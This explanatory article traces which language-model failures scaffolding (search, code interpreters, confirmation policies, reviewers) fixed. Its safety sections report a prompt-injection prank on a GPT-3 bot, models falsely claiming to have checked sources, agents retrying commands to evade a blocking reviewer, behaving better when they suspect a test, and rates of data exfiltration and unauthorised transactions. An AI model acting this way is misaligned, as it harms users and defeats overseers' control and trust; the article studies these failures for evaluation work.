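# Which language model failures scaffolding fixed and which persisted

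## Language models and the scaffolding built around them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, one short piece at a time, from patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models are known to get sums wrong, cite sources that do not exist, give false accounts of their own work, follow instructions that strangers have slipped into their input, and lose track of instructions from earlier in a conversation. Since 2022, developers have worked on these failures by changing how they train the models and by building scaffolding. Scaffolding is software and text added around a model without changing it, such as search, tools, checkers, filters, memory and standing prompts. Some of the failures have since become rare, but others persist in products that have all of these additions. Nearly every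 product of 2026 combines better training with more scaffolding, so it takes some care to tell which of the two removed a given failure.

### How developers make a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, short chunks that are often a common word or a piece of a longer one. In pre-training, the longest stage, the model processes enormous amounts of this text and learns to predict what comes next. Each prediction leads to small adjustments in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. According to Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), the finished model does not store text the way a database does, and it has no access to its training material.

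A model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than answering questions. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this with Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Given the prompt "List three causes of World War I", the pre-trained version produced what looked like a page from a homework-help website, with user numbers and a timestamp from 2013.

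Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, people judge which are better, and developers adjust the weights to make answers like those more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the reward can be based on that check instead of people's judgements.

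Large companies publish little about these stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes nearly everything, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for a model with 32 billion weights. Its main pre-training covered 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and sample reasoning, and another 100 billion meant to help the model handle long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, compared with about nine days for post-training. Post-training still shapes much of what a user notices, such as tone, formatting and where an answer ends.

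A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so its stored knowledge has a cut-off date. According to the University of New Mexico explainer, the model cannot reliably flag questions that fall beyond that date.

### What the model has in front of it

When answering, a model can draw on its weights and on the text in its context window, which is the stretch of tokens it can take in at once. Olmo 3 accepts about 65,000 tokens, while the first version of ChatGPT accepted about 4,000, or roughly 3,000 English words.

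The model's input usually begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the user rarely sees. Descriptions of any available tools come with it, followed by the conversation so far and any documents the user or the software has added. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens, with markers to show who supplied each part.

A model also has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes. It answers one prompt and stops. Conversations seem continuous because the software pastes the earlier messages back into the context window at every turn. If the conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarise some of it. This is why *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats the whole surrounding system as a device for managing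 context, which should give the model everything useful for the task at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

### One question through a scaffolded system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot by what percentage Utah's population grew between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. Before the user types anything, the software gives the model a system prompt. The prompt lists a search tool the model can use and sets a policy, which might be to search for figures that need a source and link to the pages it relies on.

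The model's first output is then a search call, a short request in a fixed format that contains a query such as "Utah population 2010 2020 census". The model cannot run the search itself, so the software recognises the format, sends the query to a search engine and waits for results. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this stage in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' messages ran to more than 20 words, while almost all the models' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The median number of queries per question ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok, and later queries tended to be narrower, with exact dates, places and names.

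The software then pastes the returned text into the context window. This process, called retrieval, adds information the model's weights may lack or hold only in garbled form. It also brings in a lot of other material. ChatGPT questions that led to a search drew about 43 links on average.

Once the two census counts (2,763,885 and 3,271,616) are in its context, the model can write a draft. In many systems, it first uses a code tool to calculate the percentage increase, which is 18.4%. The tool does the arithmetic exactly, but the result is correct only if the model has passed it the right numbers.

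Some systems then check the draft. A program might test whether both counts appear on the cited page and send the draft back if they do not. This check is an external verifier, because it does not depend on the judgement of the model that wrote the answer. If the same model rereads its draft without new evidence, the step is a self-check. Finally, the software turns the references into links, runs any content filters, shows the answer, and may save a note for later conversations.

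An agent is a model in a system that repeats this cycle many times, acting on files, programs or websites and feeding each result into the next step. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states, a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffolding together.

### Where scaffolding ends and training begins

Engineers also call scaffolding a "harness", though some use "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and runs its tools. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after a staff member asked around at a large machine-learning conference in 2026 and heard differing explanations of the terms. There is more agreement that scaffolding excludes training, which changes the model's weights. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, leaves fine-tuning out of its definition, and *Self-Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for everything that governs how a fixed model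 works as an agent. By this standard, even a bare chat window is trivial scaffolding, as *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) observes, because code must format the input and display the reply.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, can come from scaffolding or from training. It is scaffolding when a prompt asks for the steps, because the model doesn't write them without the prompt. But developers now train models to write these steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. The Olmo team made a "Think" version and an "Instruct" version from the same pre-trained model, and only the "Think" version writes out its reasoning. Reasoning learned this way counts as post-training, even though it appears as text in the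 context window.

In the other case, a model has learned in training to call a search tool, and the credit has to be split between post-training and scaffolding. Post-training put the habit of searching and the skill of writing queries into the weights. The scaffolding is the search engine, the code that carries out the call, and the pages that come back.

Amani and colleagues measured part of this split. They took other people's published reconstructions of the search instructions in three OpenAI models' system prompts and gave one model's instructions to another. The model o4-mini searched on 634 of 1,000 questions with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. The reverse swap raised GPT-5.3-chat's count only from 140 to 169. So the instructions affected how often the models searched, but most of the difference between the two came from the models themselves. The split is approximate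 because the reconstructions may not match the real prompts exactly.

Developers can also try to train a model to match a scaffold's results without the scaffold. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They put a small model inside a search procedure, recorded the steps, and trained a "student" model of the same size to reproduce those records alone. On bracket-matching and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the student stayed well below the scaffolded model, whatever the amount or format of the training data. On competition mathematics, a scaffold that called a model of 1.7 billion weights 85 times per problem reached 43.6% accuracy, while the student, answering in a single pass, levelled off near 36%. A student of 4 billion weights closed that gap. On a separate arithmetic task, a longer chain of thought also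 closed the gap between the student and the scaffolded model.

A program that calls a language model repeatedly can supply computation that the model lacks. One example is deciding whether any route leads from *s* to *t* on a map of one-way streets. Suppose the model can only tell whether a street runs directly from one given point to another, a simple lookup that constant-depth circuits (the class AC⁰) can do. A short program around the model can still solve the whole problem by breadth-first search. It keeps a list of the points reached so far, asks which streets lead out of each, adds the new points, and stops when it reaches *t* or has no points left to check. The full route problem is as hard as any in a class called NL. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, and one pass through them stays inside a class called TC⁰, which adds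 majority votes to constant-depth circuits. Most specialists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no transformer of reasonable size can answer the route question for every map in one pass, or even with a chain of thought that grows only as the logarithm of the map's size.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Harness-Zero, a method that trains a model inside a specialised scaffold and then runs it in a generic one. The trained model can outperform the original model running in the specialised scaffold, and it keeps over 80% of the behaviours that had depended on that scaffold. This need not conflict with the findings of Gai and colleagues, because the Harness-Zero model still runs inside a scaffold, whereas their student models had none. Specialised instructions and behaviours seem easier to train into the weights than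 the search loop itself. A gain that came from scaffolding in 2022 may come from post-training in 2026, and separating the two requires comparing the same model with and without the scaffold.

### The models of late 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with almost no scaffolding. It could not search, use a calculator, run code or remember earlier conversations. Its failures were easy to produce. Asked to multiply 4,738 by 6,295 (the answer is 29,825,710), a model of that time would typically return a number of about the right size, with plausible first and last digits and errors in the middle. Asked for scholarly articles on a narrow subject, it could give an author, title, journal and page numbers for an article that did not exist. If the user then asked whether it had looked the article up, it might say yes, although it had no connection to any database.

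People publicly talked models out of their instructions for fun. In September 2022, pranksters targeted a Twitter account that used OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 to post cheerful replies about remote work. They told it to ignore its instructions, and it claimed responsibility for the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Models also stopped following instructions as conversations grew longer. A user might ask at the outset for answers of no more than 50 words and find, a dozen exchanges later, that the answers had grown long again. Once the conversation exceeded the context window, the request was no longer in the model's input.

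### What developers added

Several remedies predated ChatGPT. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues, mostly at Facebook's AI laboratory, introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches passages from Wikipedia and gives them to the model along with the question. They trained the retriever and the model together, but most later systems put the passages into the prompt of an unchanged model. In December 2021 OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to operate a text-only browser by imitating human users, and to quote the pages it found. ReAct, which researchers at Princeton and Google published in October 2022, produced similar behavior mainly through prompting. The model alternates between writing a line of reasoning and taking an action such as a search, and reads the result before continuing.

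Toolformer, published by Meta in February 2023, returned to training models to use tools. The model inserted calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, and its developers kept for training only the calls that made the following words easier to predict. A month later, OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to web browsing, a code interpreter and other companies' services. These early systems used models far weaker than current ones. The first popular attempts at autonomous agents also appeared that spring, including AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue goals set by the user. Some people expected this kind of scaffolding to lead quickly to human-level AI, but according to AISafety.info, it did not.

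From late 2024, developers shifted their emphasis to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, had learned to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Search-R1, an academic project, trained models to search while reasoning and rewarded them for correct final answers. OpenAI similarly trained o3 and o4-mini to use tools. Amani and colleagues describe this as a move from imitating human browsing to building the whole search cycle into the model.

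Better tool use made longer tasks practical, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex became common products in 2025. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* describes a shift from single replies to agents that plan, call tools and keep external memory. The scaffolding around these agents has grown as a result, and may include a sandbox (a closed-off workspace for running programs), notes the agent writes to files for itself, and compaction, which condenses older material before the context window fills up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists web search, file search, a code interpreter, a command line and control of a computer's screen among the tools the model supports. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously, to the model's system card.

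## What counts as fixing a failure

Suppose an office agent sometimes emails a customer list to the wrong person, and its developer adds software to prevent this. The software may remove the failure, so the agent no longer makes the mistake, or reduce it, so the agent makes the mistake less often. It may hide the failure, if the agent keeps making the mistake but a filter catches the email before the user notices. Or it may replace the failure with another, if the agent now asks permission so often that the work takes longer than before. The residual failure is whatever remains of the original mistake while the software is in place and working.

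Developers can rarely prove that they have removed a failure, because a test shows only that it did not occur this time. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a failure occurs in none of *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. OpenAI ran 151 tasks in which misleading notifications nudged its "dots" agents towards inappropriate actions, and saw no misaligned behaviour. By the rule of thumb, the agents could still go wrong on up to about 2% of such tasks.

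Scaffolding can hide a failure without removing it, and the two are easy to confuse. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model called Auto-review checks certain commands before they run and blocks those it judges unsafe. A blocked command does no damage, but the main model still wrote it and may try again. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before GPT-6 Astra, tried to get around a denial in 5% of test runs at its maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command. This tendency can still cause damage when the reviewer misses an unsafe command or someone runs the model without the reviewer. For this reason, OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on the model without the safeguards used in its products.

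A test can also miss failures if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 8.83% of runs, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked whether such suspicion could explain the lower failure rate of GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra. GPT-6 Sol drew 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 37% fewer excluding tasks where any of the three models showed suspicion in its written reasoning. Written suspicion therefore does not explain the improvement, though a model could also suspect a test without writing it down.

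### When the model and the scaffolding change together

Companies often update a model and its scaffolding at the same time. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also updated the Codex harness to speed up computer use. It reported that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark finished 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure reflects the new model and the new harness together, so it doesn't show what either would have done alone.

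Papers often present gains of two to four points between models as meaningful advances, but changing the scaffold alone can raise a score by more. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Someone who tested an older model in the standard scaffold and a newer one in Claude Code could therefore find a gain of nine or ten points even if the two models were equally capable.

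### The two-by-two comparison

The remedy is to test the older and the newer model, each with and without the scaffolding. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes such a comparison. The company placed agents in simulated workplace applications, including email, messaging, project management and sales software. It deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The scaffolding was a confirmation policy, a written instruction that tells the agent when it must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI's users get this policy by default.

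| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
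| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The share of failures that a change removed is the drop in the failure rate divided by the old rate. The policy alone removed (18.8 − 8.0) / 18.8, or 57%, of GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned outcomes. The newer model alone removed 82%, and the two together removed 84%.

The first two shares add up to far more than 84%, so the policy and the newer model mostly prevented the same failures. On Astra, the policy lowered the rate by only 0.4 points, about 12% of the remaining failures. If it had cut Astra's rate by the same proportion as GPT-5.6 Sol's, Astra's rate would have fallen to about 1.4%.

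This overlap means the credit depends on the order of the changes. If a company adds the policy first and the new model second, the policy accounts for 10.8 points of the improvement and the model for 5.0. In the opposite order, the model accounts for 15.4 points and the policy for 0.4. Averaging the two orders gives 10.2 points to the model and 5.6 to the policy, but that is only a convention for dividing the credit. A before-and-after comparison would show only the fall from 18.8% to 3.0%, which is consistent with either division.

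Even four cells do not separate two possible explanations for Astra's improvement. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, so some of what the policy requires may already be in Astra's weights. That would fit the theory that training absorbs scaffolding. The improvement could also come from better general judgement. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have to test a version of Astra without this training.

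Giving Astra the policy did not reduce data exfiltration, which means sending private information where it should not go. The rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI gives no margins of error, so these are best read as the same rate, even though the model was trained to follow the policy. One possible reason is that a rule about asking first helps only if the agent recognises when to ask, and a confidential figure in an ordinary document is easier to overlook than a purchase. With the policy, exfiltration was Astra's most common failure in these tests.

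The comparison also covers only bad outcomes. If the policy made agents stop for approval unnecessarily, it replaced some failures with interruptions, and the rates above would not include those interruptions.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI published a second comparison of two models with and without scaffolding, this time testing Auto-review on a computer-use safety benchmark. Auto-review cut the failure rate of the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0% to 4.3%, a reduction of 80%. It cut Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%, a reduction of 25%. Again, the scaffold and the newer model overlap in the failures they fix, even though Auto-review blocks actions from outside the model and the confirmation policy relies on the model to comply.

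### Counting failures by type

The overall failure rate can fall while some kinds of failure become more common. *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The agent was tested on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps. The scaffolding called the same unchanged model separately to condense the history while keeping items such as login tokens, to choose the next action, and to correct the proposed code against the apps' documentation. GPT-4o then assigned each failed task a main cause.

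| Main cause of failure | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Login or credentials | 46 | 43 |
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 |
| Wrong parameters for a command | 29 | 15 |
| Missing or misnamed command | 13 | 17 |
| Context length | 1 | 0 |
| All other causes | 31 | 29 |
| Total failed tasks (of 168) | 163 | 158 |

Context-length failures fell only from one to zero. The drop in wrong parameters is better evidence of a fix, because the corrector was given the documentation and the errors nearly halved. Reasoning and planning failures rose from 43 to 54, and from 26.4% to 34.2% of all failures.

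McClendon and colleagues use the term "unmasking" for cases where fixing one failure exposes another. An agent that gets its commands wrong fails before a poor plan would matter. Once the scaffolding corrects the commands, the agent gets further and fails because of the plan instead. The totals support this explanation, because parameter failures fell by 14 while completed tasks rose by only five. But the totals don't show whether individual tasks moved from one cause of failure to another, and GPT-4o may have misclassified some failures.

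The scaffolding also replaced some errors with new ones. The corrector could not see the conversation history, which kept it from repeating the agent's earlier mistakes, but on the hardest tasks it sometimes invented placeholder values for login tokens that the agent had obtained several steps before. The overall gain is also uncertain because the agent completed so few tasks (five without the scaffolding and ten with it), and the 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap.

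### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI announced Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, confirms that figure and also reports a score of 62.7% for the same model.

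The two headline figures differ in both scaffolding and reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness at maximum effort, and the 99.9% from its Provider Adapter harness at high effort. At equal effort, changing the scaffolding from Standard to Provider Adapter raised the score by about 36 points at maximum effort (62.7% to 98.6%) and about 45 points at high effort (54.8% to 99.9%).

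OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the cause a few weeks earlier, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

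These changes closed 29% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and a perfect score, and 96% of Astra's gap at maximum effort. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, but the changes closed more of the gap for the better model, whereas the confirmation policy helped the better model much less. A capable model may not need a reminder to be careful, but it cannot recall reasoning that the software has deleted, and it may make better use of that reasoning once it is restored.

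People can reasonably disagree about whether the two settings fixed a failure of the model. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, and attributes much of the low score to the harness. ARC Prize replies in effect that its Standard harness supplies everything a player needs to solve each game, and that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The effect of extra reasoning also depends on the harness. Across the six effort settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter.

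By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 above 97%. The same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above any of Astra's scores in the Standard harness, so readers need to know the setup before treating the listed scores as measures of the model alone.

### Shares of variance

An IBM study by Bandel and colleagues seems to contradict the ARC-AGI-3 result. It tested combinations of five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks, without tailoring the designs to each benchmark (Rodionov, 2026, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*). According to *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), a blog post on the study, the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variance in performance and the agent design explained 0.6%.

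Variance measures how widely the scores spread around their average. A share of 0.6% means that the five designs had nearly equal averages across the models and tasks. The effect of changing the design can still depend on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose model A scores 60 in one scaffold and 40 in another, while model B scores 40 in the first and 60 in the second. Both scaffolds average 50, so the scaffold's own share of the variance is zero, yet swapping scaffolds changes each model's score by 20 points.

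*MedicalHarness* (2026) calculates the harness share of score variation as (SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T, where SS_T is the total variation in scores, SS_H is the part due to differences between the harnesses' average scores, and SS_MH is the part due to particular pairings of model and harness. In the example, that share is 100%. Real results are less extreme, but *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found harness effects in particular pairings, whose direction depended on the model. Rodionov notes that agent design still mattered within a single model in the IBM study.

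A variance study also measures only the differences among the scaffolds it includes. If all five designs provide the same tool, that tool contributes nothing to the variance, even if every agent would fail without it. The IBM study included ReAct and Claude Code, both of which run a model in a loop with tools. The 0.6% therefore reflects the choice between working agents, not what a model would lose without a scaffold. According to the blog post, the agents also had no memory from one task to the next, so the test could not measure the benefit of designs that learn from experience.

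Other studies also found that the model usually matters more than the choice among common scaffolds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the range between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance explained by the paper's statistical model, the task environment and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

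Two similar scaffolds would likely produce a small share, but Ríos-García and colleagues also tried a much stronger form of help, giving agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. On routine work such as building a property-prediction model, just one or two successful steps improved the results. On tasks where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in an unknown sample, only a nearly complete record helped. This result is better evidence of a limit to scaffolding than the 1.5%, although the three models date from 2024 and 2025.

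Small changes to scaffolding can matter even when the model stays the same. Rodionov changed one instruction so that an agent would stop and report difficulties, and a simple program then told it to continue. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.37 to 7.29 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. The agent also used more computation, so the experiment could not show whether the instruction or the extra computation produced the gain.

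Researchers also need to know how much an agent's score varies between runs and whether they have connected each harness properly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

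## Calculation and the use of tools

Arithmetic and letter counting are good first cases because every answer is either right or wrong, and a simple program can always produce the right one. Developers began using programs for both tasks in 2022, and later trained models to do much of the work themselves by writing out the steps.

### Why models get sums wrong

To multiply 299 by 89 on paper, a person adds 299 × 9 = 2,691 and 299 × 80 = 23,920 to get 26,611. The hundreds column holds a 6, a 9 and a 1 carried from the tens, which makes 16, so the hundreds digit is 6. People add from right to left, so they already have the carry when they need it. A language model writes from left to right, so if it answers directly, it has to choose the hundreds digit before it has written anything about the tens. It must also fit all the partial products and carries into the fixed amount of computation available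 for each token.

*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the technology, reports that a model working without help gave 26,911 for a product whose correct value is 26,611. Only one of the five digits was wrong, and the answer was about 1.1% too large. For 378 × 64, the model gave 24,072 instead of 24,192.

Near misses like these are common. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, with no tools and no room to write out steps. The wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, were off by 1.1% on average. The model got 66.6% of the problems right when neither number had more than two digits, but only 26.5% when both had three. Accuracy also fell as more columns produced a carry. The models seem to handle the rough size of a number better than its exact digits. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*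 (2026), a survey, notes that models find the first digit of a result more easily than the last, although the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

### Why models miscount letters

A model receives a word as tokens, each represented by a number, rather than as letters. How a word is split varies between models. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes four to nine tokens, depending on the model.

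Suppose the software splits "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". These contain one, zero and two r's, which add up to three. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that this addition works for any word, so splitting a word does not destroy the information needed to count its letters. But the model must have learned how many r's each token contains, and *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) notes that one gap in that knowledge makes the total wrong. A model that counts only one r in "berry" will answer 2, which *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives as the usual answer at the time.

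Tokens explain less of the problem than this example suggests. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, none newer than 2024, on words of 4 to 10 letters. The models counted the occurrences of a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-4o, did so 89.5% of the time. On average, correct answers correlated only very weakly with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05), and more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when the models had to give a letter's position in the word, and the models did worse the longer the token that contained the letter.

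Some models even hold the right count internally and still give a wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Datta, Marreddy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the count from the internal activity of small open models. The early and middle layers contained the right count, but a few components in the last layers suppressed it and favoured a wrong one. The models scored close to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three answers, and those with 9 billion weights showed the same pattern as those with 2 billion.

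### Working in text and working in code

One remedy is to have the model write out its steps. When the prompt included a worked example of long multiplication, the model in *Large Language Models* got all three test products right, compared with one without the example. ChatGPT would correctly count three r's in "strawberry" if a user asked it to list the letters in order and then count the r's in its list. Each written step puts an intermediate result into the context window, where the model can use it for the next step.

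The other remedy is to hand the operation to a program. For the multiplication, the model writes `print(299 * 89)`. The scaffolding runs this line in an interpreter, the software that executes Python code, and pastes the result, 26611, into the model's context. For the letter count, the model writes `"strawberry".count("r")`, and the interpreter goes through the ten characters and returns 3. Copying the word into the command does not require information about its spelling. Because the model does no counting, this remedy works whether the tokens or the last layers caused the miscount.

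### The first program-aided systems

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, November 2022) tested this on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The prompt showed a few word problems, each solved by a short Python program. Codex then wrote a program for a new problem, and an interpreter ran it. For comparison, Codex also solved the problems by chain of thought, doing the arithmetic itself.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, having the model write programs instead of using chain of thought raised accuracy from 65.6% to 72.0%. Gao and colleagues then made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with chain of thought and to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so the failure was mainly in the arithmetic.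 On a task of counting objects of one kind in a mixed list, programs raised accuracy from 73.0% to 96.7%.

The gain depended on the interpreter. When Codex had to work out the result of its own program without one, it scored 23.2% on GSM8K. The method also required a model that was good enough at programming. With the weaker text-davinci-001, chain of thought did better than writing programs.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried much the same idea on eight datasets in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* and found an average gain of about 12 points. On FinQA, a set of questions about company accounts where figures often run to millions, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%, even though the scoring let chain-of-thought answers be slightly off. A program can do a chain of 50 additions in a few lines, but Chen and colleagues point out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time gets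 the whole chain right only about 0.5% of the time.

On GSM8K, Codex gained more from writing programs for an interpreter to run than from having a calculator correct the equations in its finished chain of thought. The calculator raised its score from 63.1% to 65.4%, while programs raised it to 71.6%. Codex had written the wrong program for most of the remaining 28.4% of questions, and an interpreter cannot correct a wrong program. GPT-4, a better model, made fewer of these mistakes. It scored 92.0% with chain of thought and 97.2% with programs, so the interpreter removed 65% of its errors but only 23% of Codex's. On FinQA the shares were about equal, at 38% for GPT-4 and 40% for Codex.

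These two experiments did not change the model's weights. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model of 6.7 billion weights on text containing tool calls. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, the original model scored 7.5%. After training, it scored 14.8% with its tools switched off and 40.4% with them on. GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. Most of the gain therefore required the calculator, though the model had to be trained to call it.

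### What training took over

Later models learned to write out long calculations without a prompt that showed them how. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, answered 3 to the "strawberry" question unaided after about 22 seconds of reasoning.

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this written reasoning contributes. The researchers gave eight models 500 problems of each type, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and told them not to use tools. The table shows the results for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at its release in 2025. With minimal reasoning, it wrote about 21 tokens per problem.

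| Exactly correct answers, GPT-5 | Minimal reasoning | Maximum reasoning | Tokens per problem at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Mean of a list | 33.2% | 73.8% | 3,613 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 46.8% | 28,086 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 19,709 |

Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5 used a hidden calculator, so they treat its scores as upper bounds. But GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, reached 87.2% on multiplication at maximum reasoning, so a hidden tool is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

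Models have improved much less at answering without written reasoning. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but even the leading models still cannot solve five-digit ones. Post-training has thus replaced much of what PAL's interpreter did, but the models use far more computation. GPT-5 needed thousands of tokens to find a product that a one-line program returns immediately. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often still use tools for large sums.

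Encoding numbers differently might make both remedies less necessary. Kreitner and colleagues encoded each number as a single token built from its binary digits, and small models trained on this encoding learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from how current models receive numbers. Splitting numbers into single-digit tokens is not enough, however. Google's small Gemma 4 model receives numbers this way and got only 28.8% of Bolton and colleagues' problems right.

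### Three decisions that stay with the model

A model with access to a calculator has to decide whether to call it, what to send it, and whether to rely on the result.

Scaffolding can influence whether a model calls a tool. A model normally begins a tool call only when the marker that opens one is its most likely next token. Schick and colleagues let Toolformer begin a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely. On a test of completing factual statements, the share of items with a call rose from 40.3% to 98.1%, and accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%. But the model lost its tendency to reserve tool calls for items it would otherwise have got wrong.

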